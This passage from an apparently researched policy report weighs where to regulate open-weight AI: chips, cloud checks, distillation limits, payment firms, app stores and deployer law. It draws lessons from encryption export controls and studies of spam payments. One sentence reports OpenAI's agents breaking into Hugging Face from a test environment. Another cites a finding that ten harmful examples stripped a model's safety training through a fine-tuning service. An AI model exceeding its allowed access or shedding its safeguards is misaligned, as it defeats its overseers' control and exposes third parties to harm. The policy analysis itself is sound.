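Some critics think the laws use the wrong measure. They argue that the danger depends on how people use a model, how much computing they give it and what they connect it to, and that training compute measures none of these. The evidence on deepfakes supports this view, since people made those with models far from the frontier. So does the evidence from biology, where the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained used less than a seventeenth of the computing in the EU's lower threshold and does not generate language.

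Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, objects for a different reason. He thinks governments should watch access to models and the labs' own security, and leave the models alone. His main example is the White House's accusation that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable. The government says Moonshot used evasive means to access Anthropic's service and reached restricted chips through Thailand. Stout considers this a failure to guard the service. The lab can see account creation, payments and unusual patterns of questions long before a regulator can, so it can prevent the abuse most easily.

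Stout's proposal still puts the burden on the labs. It would replace duties tied to the size of a model with duties to secure the service and the test environment. The duty to secure the test environment might have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. The proposal offers less protection against misuse of weights that developers choose to publish, which Stout accepts because he thinks defenders need cheap open models too.

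The two positions conflict most over open-weight developers. Requiring developers to test models before release makes sense if some models are too dangerous to publish, and the requirement then has to cover Moonshot as well as Anthropic. A rule that covers only American labs would delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability if they were the only ones close to developing it. K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure, so that delay could be short.

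## Other points at which AI could be controlled

Rules for frontier developers become much less effective once people can get the same capability elsewhere. Governments could also act at other steps between chip manufacturing and the user, and two older cases can help them choose where. The United States limited exports of encryption for decades but could not stop it from spreading. Researchers who studied e-mail spam found that a few banks handled most of the payments for the products it advertised.

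### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, governments and armed forces were almost its only customers, and the United States licensed its export as it did weapons. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, responded when civilians took up the subject in the 1970s. The agency hoped that an expert committee would recommend legal limits on research. The committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers for comment, and the government then relied on export licences to control products.

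The licences weakened encryption inside the United States too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a strong version for home and a weak one for export was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the weaker product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone.

The strength of a good encryption system depends on the length of its key. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys had no more than 40 bits. A personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, and a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or about 65,000, times as long. By the late 1990s customers wanted 128 bits.

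Individuals could ignore the limit more easily than companies. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an e-mail encryption program with far longer keys than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it.

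Foreign companies also filled the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. A count of products also does not show how many people used them. But the German start-up Brokat won half of the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers could, according to a government advisory committee cited in the survey.

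In January 2000 the US government largely stopped using key length to decide which encryption products companies could export. Diffie and Landau, who worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and wanted looser rules, still judge that the export controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. The controls worked while few companies made encryption and most of those companies were American.

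The weak products remained in use after the rules ended. About fifteen years later, *Imperfect forward secrecy* showed that an attacker could force some secure connections down to the old export-grade encryption. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4% were vulnerable.

### The banks behind spam

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) looked for the step in selling through spam that sellers would find hardest to replace. Most earlier efforts against spam had tried to filter the messages or shut down the websites they advertised.

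Between August and October 2010, researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, partly by running captured copies of the software that sends it. By visiting the sites and grouping similar pages with software, they linked most of the pages selling medicines, replica watches and pirated software to 45 sales programmes, which paid spammers a commission. They then tried to buy goods 120 times with prepaid Visa cards. Banks authorised 76 purchases and completed 56, and the card records identified each seller's bank.

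A single sale could involve five countries. For one Viagra advertisement, the web address came from a Russian registrar, the site ran on a machine in Brazil, and the payment page was in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and a package arrived from India ten days later.

Only 13 banks handled the authorised purchases, and three banks served the sellers of more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. A single Russian registrar had also supplied almost 40% of the web addresses, but a spammer could replace an address for under a dollar, and new servers were cheap. By contrast, opening a new merchant account took at least several days, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers.

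Card companies and brand owners soon tested the idea. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years while brand owners reported sellers' accounts to the card networks. When an account with a complaint went out of use, the seller continued at the same bank in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 67 of 185 cases when there was no complaint.

Counterfeit software sellers did worst because brand owners went after every new account. Many of these programmes closed. Online pharmacies adapted by phoning customers or asking for identity documents to catch undercover buyers. Those checks put off real customers too, and one marketer complained that only about 10% of his orders went through.

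The inventors of e-mail could not have done this, and the companies whose software was pirated could do it only by complaining to the card networks. The point of control was a bank that had nothing to do with the technology, and the method worked because the sellers depended on payments from ordinary people. It could also work against a company that sells subscriptions for making sexual deepfakes. It would do little against a government's hackers, or against someone making such images at home for free.

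### Chips and export controls

AI chips are physical goods, and few companies can make the best ones. Controls on them affect who can train a frontier model and who can run a large one for many users at once. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of published weights but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are probably the best candidate because, unlike weights, they can't be downloaded.

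Some chips get past the controls anyway. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, roughly a quarter of the number Moonshot reportedly used for K3. A company can also rent chips in another country. Chip controls do not affect people who adapt small models, since a deepfake maker needs only one graphics card.

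The controls also harm countries they do not target. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%, according to figures Gomes takes from Epoch AI. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI chips. Companies elsewhere depend on foreign suppliers, and those suppliers' governments can cut off access.

Encryption controls helped foreign competitors grow, and chip controls likewise give China a reason to build its own chip industry. But advanced chips are much harder to make than encryption software, so chip controls could cause a longer and more valuable delay.

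### Cloud and inference providers

Most people who run a very large open-weight model have to rent the machines. A rule for cloud companies could therefore reach users of Kimi K3 whom Moonshot can no longer refuse. Goemans and colleagues consider three kinds of check:

- The provider could verify who its customers are, as banks do.
- Automated filters could look for dangerous requests, such as work on pathogens, and keep records only when they find one.
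- The provider could watch for unusual bursts of computing, which might come from someone searching software for flaws on a large scale.

Each check has problems. Identity checks may conflict with privacy law, and a criminal can evade them by using a front company. Filters are difficult to apply to customers who rent bare machines and run their own software. Heavy computing may be too common to stand out. The checks look more useful in combination, if a provider inspects a customer's records only when a filter finds dangerous content and computing use jumps at the same time. But nobody has studied in depth whether this is practical or legal.

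Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models as they run. Commercial providers already use technology suitable for 15 of them. The rating measures whether the technology exists, not whether it would stop an attacker. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that controls its own computers.

The assessment also assumes that people use commercial providers, so it leaves out those who run models on their own equipment. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let them run compressed models on a home computer. Cloud rules would therefore cover the strongest open-weight models best at first, but less well as small models improve. For cloud customers, the main drawback would be less privacy, because providers would have to examine some of their requests.

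### Limits on distillation

A closed lab can look for customers who collect its model's answers in bulk to train their own models, and a government can punish those who use false identities to do so. Developers trying to catch up can still spread their requests over thousands of accounts, switch to another lab's model, train on the answers of an open-weight model or rely on their own research.

A broad ban on distillation would harm ordinary developers, because it is a common way to make small, cheap models. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, openly used Moonshot's models to produce training data. Rules against fraud and breach of contract would still allow such work, but American courts would have difficulty enforcing them against a company in China.

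### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 press reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July more than 200 companies and other organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed, also signed, but Anthropic did not.

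The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledged that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure.

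Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website a few days later. He opposed a ban on open weights and denied that Anthropic had ever wanted one. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Such a government could do this with a secret model, so it hardly matters whether Chinese companies publish their weights. His other fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may add to that risk, but the proposed ban would bind only legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

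Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

He agreed with much of the letter but thought it was too confident about safety. He wrote that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to determine whether a particular open model is too dangerous.

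The letter is weakest where it compares open weights with open-source software. Programmers can find a mistake in source code and publish a repair, but researchers often cannot reliably remove a dangerous ability from a set of weights, and they cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Defenders also do not always need open models, since Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a closed one. But a small company outside such a programme may be able to afford only an open model, which is a good argument for the letter's position. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they also had a commercial interest.

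Amodei's proposals would also help his company. Chip controls and limits on distillation hold back its Chinese competitors, and testing costs a large lab relatively little. His claim that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips is hard to verify. Gomes cites DeepSeek's R1, made under export restrictions, as evidence that controls cannot prevent strong models. R1 does not contradict Amodei's view that Chinese developers will come within a few months of the leaders but not pass them, and the measurements so far fit that view.

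Mandatory tests raise the harder problem of whether a developer may publish a model that fails. If it may, the tests only warn people. If it may not, the government has banned the release of some open weights, though not open weights as a category. The signatories wanted protections tied to harms that have already happened, while Amodei wanted to act on a test result before anyone is hurt. The signatories' approach makes sense for harms that people can repair, but it could be disastrous for an engineered pandemic.

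Testing would also have to cover foreign developers. Amodei thinks China's government might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too. China's government may well have more influence over new open weights than the US government does, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. Controlling new releases is more feasible than controlling encryption was in the 1990s, provided the right governments take part, because few organisations can train a model like K3, whereas small groups of programmers in many countries could write good encryption software.

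### The argument that restrictions could backfire

Gomes accepts that open weights are risky but thinks restricting them could make AI less safe. People who lose access to a model may turn to foreign services, unofficial copies or hidden use, where nobody can check what they do. He argues that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of this use visible, but people set on avoiding oversight would still go elsewhere.

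He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This is reasonable evidence that bans lead some people to hide their use. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the survey was about employees using public AI services, and a determined attacker would probably have avoided monitored services anyway.

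Restrictions can also make some people give up. The online pharmacies kept selling after card companies acted against them, but they lost customers because of the extra checks. A government would need to know how much use had stopped, how much had moved elsewhere, and whether the remaining users were more dangerous. Neither Gomes nor the supporters of restrictions have this information.

He also notes that people can undo a model's safety training through a closed developer's fine-tuning service. In research he cites, ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to do this to one of OpenAI's models. Restricting open weights would not prevent this, although a closed developer can inspect the examples and close the user's account.

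Gomes argues that developers should be allowed to keep publishing weights, and that checks should be built into chips so that the chips can prove what they are running or limit unapproved work. But existing chips without these checks would remain in use for years, and governments could use the checks for surveillance or to shut down their opponents' computers. Gomes recognises both problems and suggests an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

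### Model-sharing sites, app stores and payment firms

Hugging Face and Civitai can remove a dangerous model, which makes it harder for casual users to find but does not remove existing copies. When Civitai banned models of real people, users moved thousands of those models to Hugging Face. LoRA files are small, so they are easy to move. The sites would need to act together to keep a model off both, and even then people could exchange files privately.

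Removing models also takes judgement, because a site that hosts millions of them cannot inspect each closely. A technique that improves a medical model may also weaken safeguards, and a site with strict rules could drive away useful work along with harmful work.

App stores control a narrower step but can enforce their rules more easily. Apple can reject an app that makes sexual deepfakes, whichever company trained the model. The maker can still offer the same service through a website. If the website charges money, payment firms can put pressure on it, as they did when they led Civitai to change its rules. Makers can avoid payment firms by offering the tool for free or taking cryptocurrency.

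Card companies can also use this power against lawful businesses. A deepfake law with a clear definition and a way to appeal would limit that risk. Without such a law, a few private companies would in effect decide which legal uses of AI can earn money.

### Laws for deployers and users

A school that buys a weapons detector can require a person to check its alerts before the police act, and a hospital can test a program on its own patients. Laws that regulate deployers like these work whether the system contains a frontier model, an open-weight model or no language model. They suit harms that depend on where the system is used, which the model's developer may know little about.

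Companies that build products can also be legally responsible. Gomes lists the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a source of liability for those who deploy modified models. This gives a business a reason to test a model after fine-tuning it, even if the AI Act does not treat the business as the model's provider.

Goemans and colleagues would put most of the extra duties on the few products that make a model much more capable, such as an advanced coding agent. The company that built the agent is best placed to test the whole system. Requiring frontier-style testing of other products would burden their makers for little benefit. A regulator would still have to identify those few highly capable products among thousands.

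A person affected by an AI agent may not know who is running it. Goemans and colleagues suggest identifiers for agents and limits on what they may access. A website could then trace a false police tip or a break-in to the company responsible if that company used the identifier, but criminals would not use one. Liability also has little effect when the person responsible has no assets, when the police cannot find them, or when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

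### Defences against any attacker

Some defences do not depend on knowing which model an attacker used. For example, a laboratory that wants to make a virus from a known genetic sequence often orders the DNA from a specialist supplier. The supplier can check the order against a list of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is.

The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with strong checks. That gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it does not bind private buyers or foreign companies. Complete screening would need most suppliers to take part, as the card networks did against spam sellers. Even then, it would miss anyone who could make the material without ordering it.

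Faster software updates protect people in a similar way, whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or none. Tighter limits on what a company's own AI tools can access do too, and might have made the Binance theft harder. These measures cost money, and small organisations are often the slowest to adopt them. As Amodei's point about vaccines shows, a defence that takes years cannot replace efforts to prevent the attack.

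Goemans and colleagues call such measures societal resilience and treat them as an addition to other rules. These measures are especially useful for dealing with models that are already public.

### Which controls suit which impacts

The best point of control differs across the five classes of impact because it depends on who could stop each impact without an unreasonable burden.

| Class of impact | Most suitable points of control | Main gap |
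|---|---|---|
| Productive uses and discoveries | Industry rules for deployers | Rules that are too heavy could slow useful adoption |
| Frequent harms | Operators of consumer products, app stores, payment firms and criminal law | Free tools on private computers |
| Rare misuse on a large scale | Tests before release, cloud checks, DNA screening and software repairs | Models already released, and attackers with a state's resources |
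| Loss of control | Rules for labs' internal work, with chip and cloud records as a check | Labs in countries that do not cooperate |
| Concentration of power | Chip controls against foreign rivals, competition law and access to open weights | Governments and companies that hold the controls |

Frontier labs appear in more than one row. xAI could change Grok's image tool for everyone, so a rule for companies that run consumer products would have addressed that harm better than a rule for payment firms. Cloud records are useful against loss of control only if someone outside the lab can inspect them, because a lab that owns its machines is its own cloud provider.

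Concentration of power is the hardest class of impact to control, because some controls could make it worse. Chip controls may keep an authoritarian government from taking the lead, but they also give the United States power over countries that cannot make chips. A licence system may prevent a dangerous release but also protect the largest labs from competitors. Open weights give people a supply of models that neither a lab nor a government can cut off, though not the newest models or the computing power to run older ones at the scale of a frontier lab.
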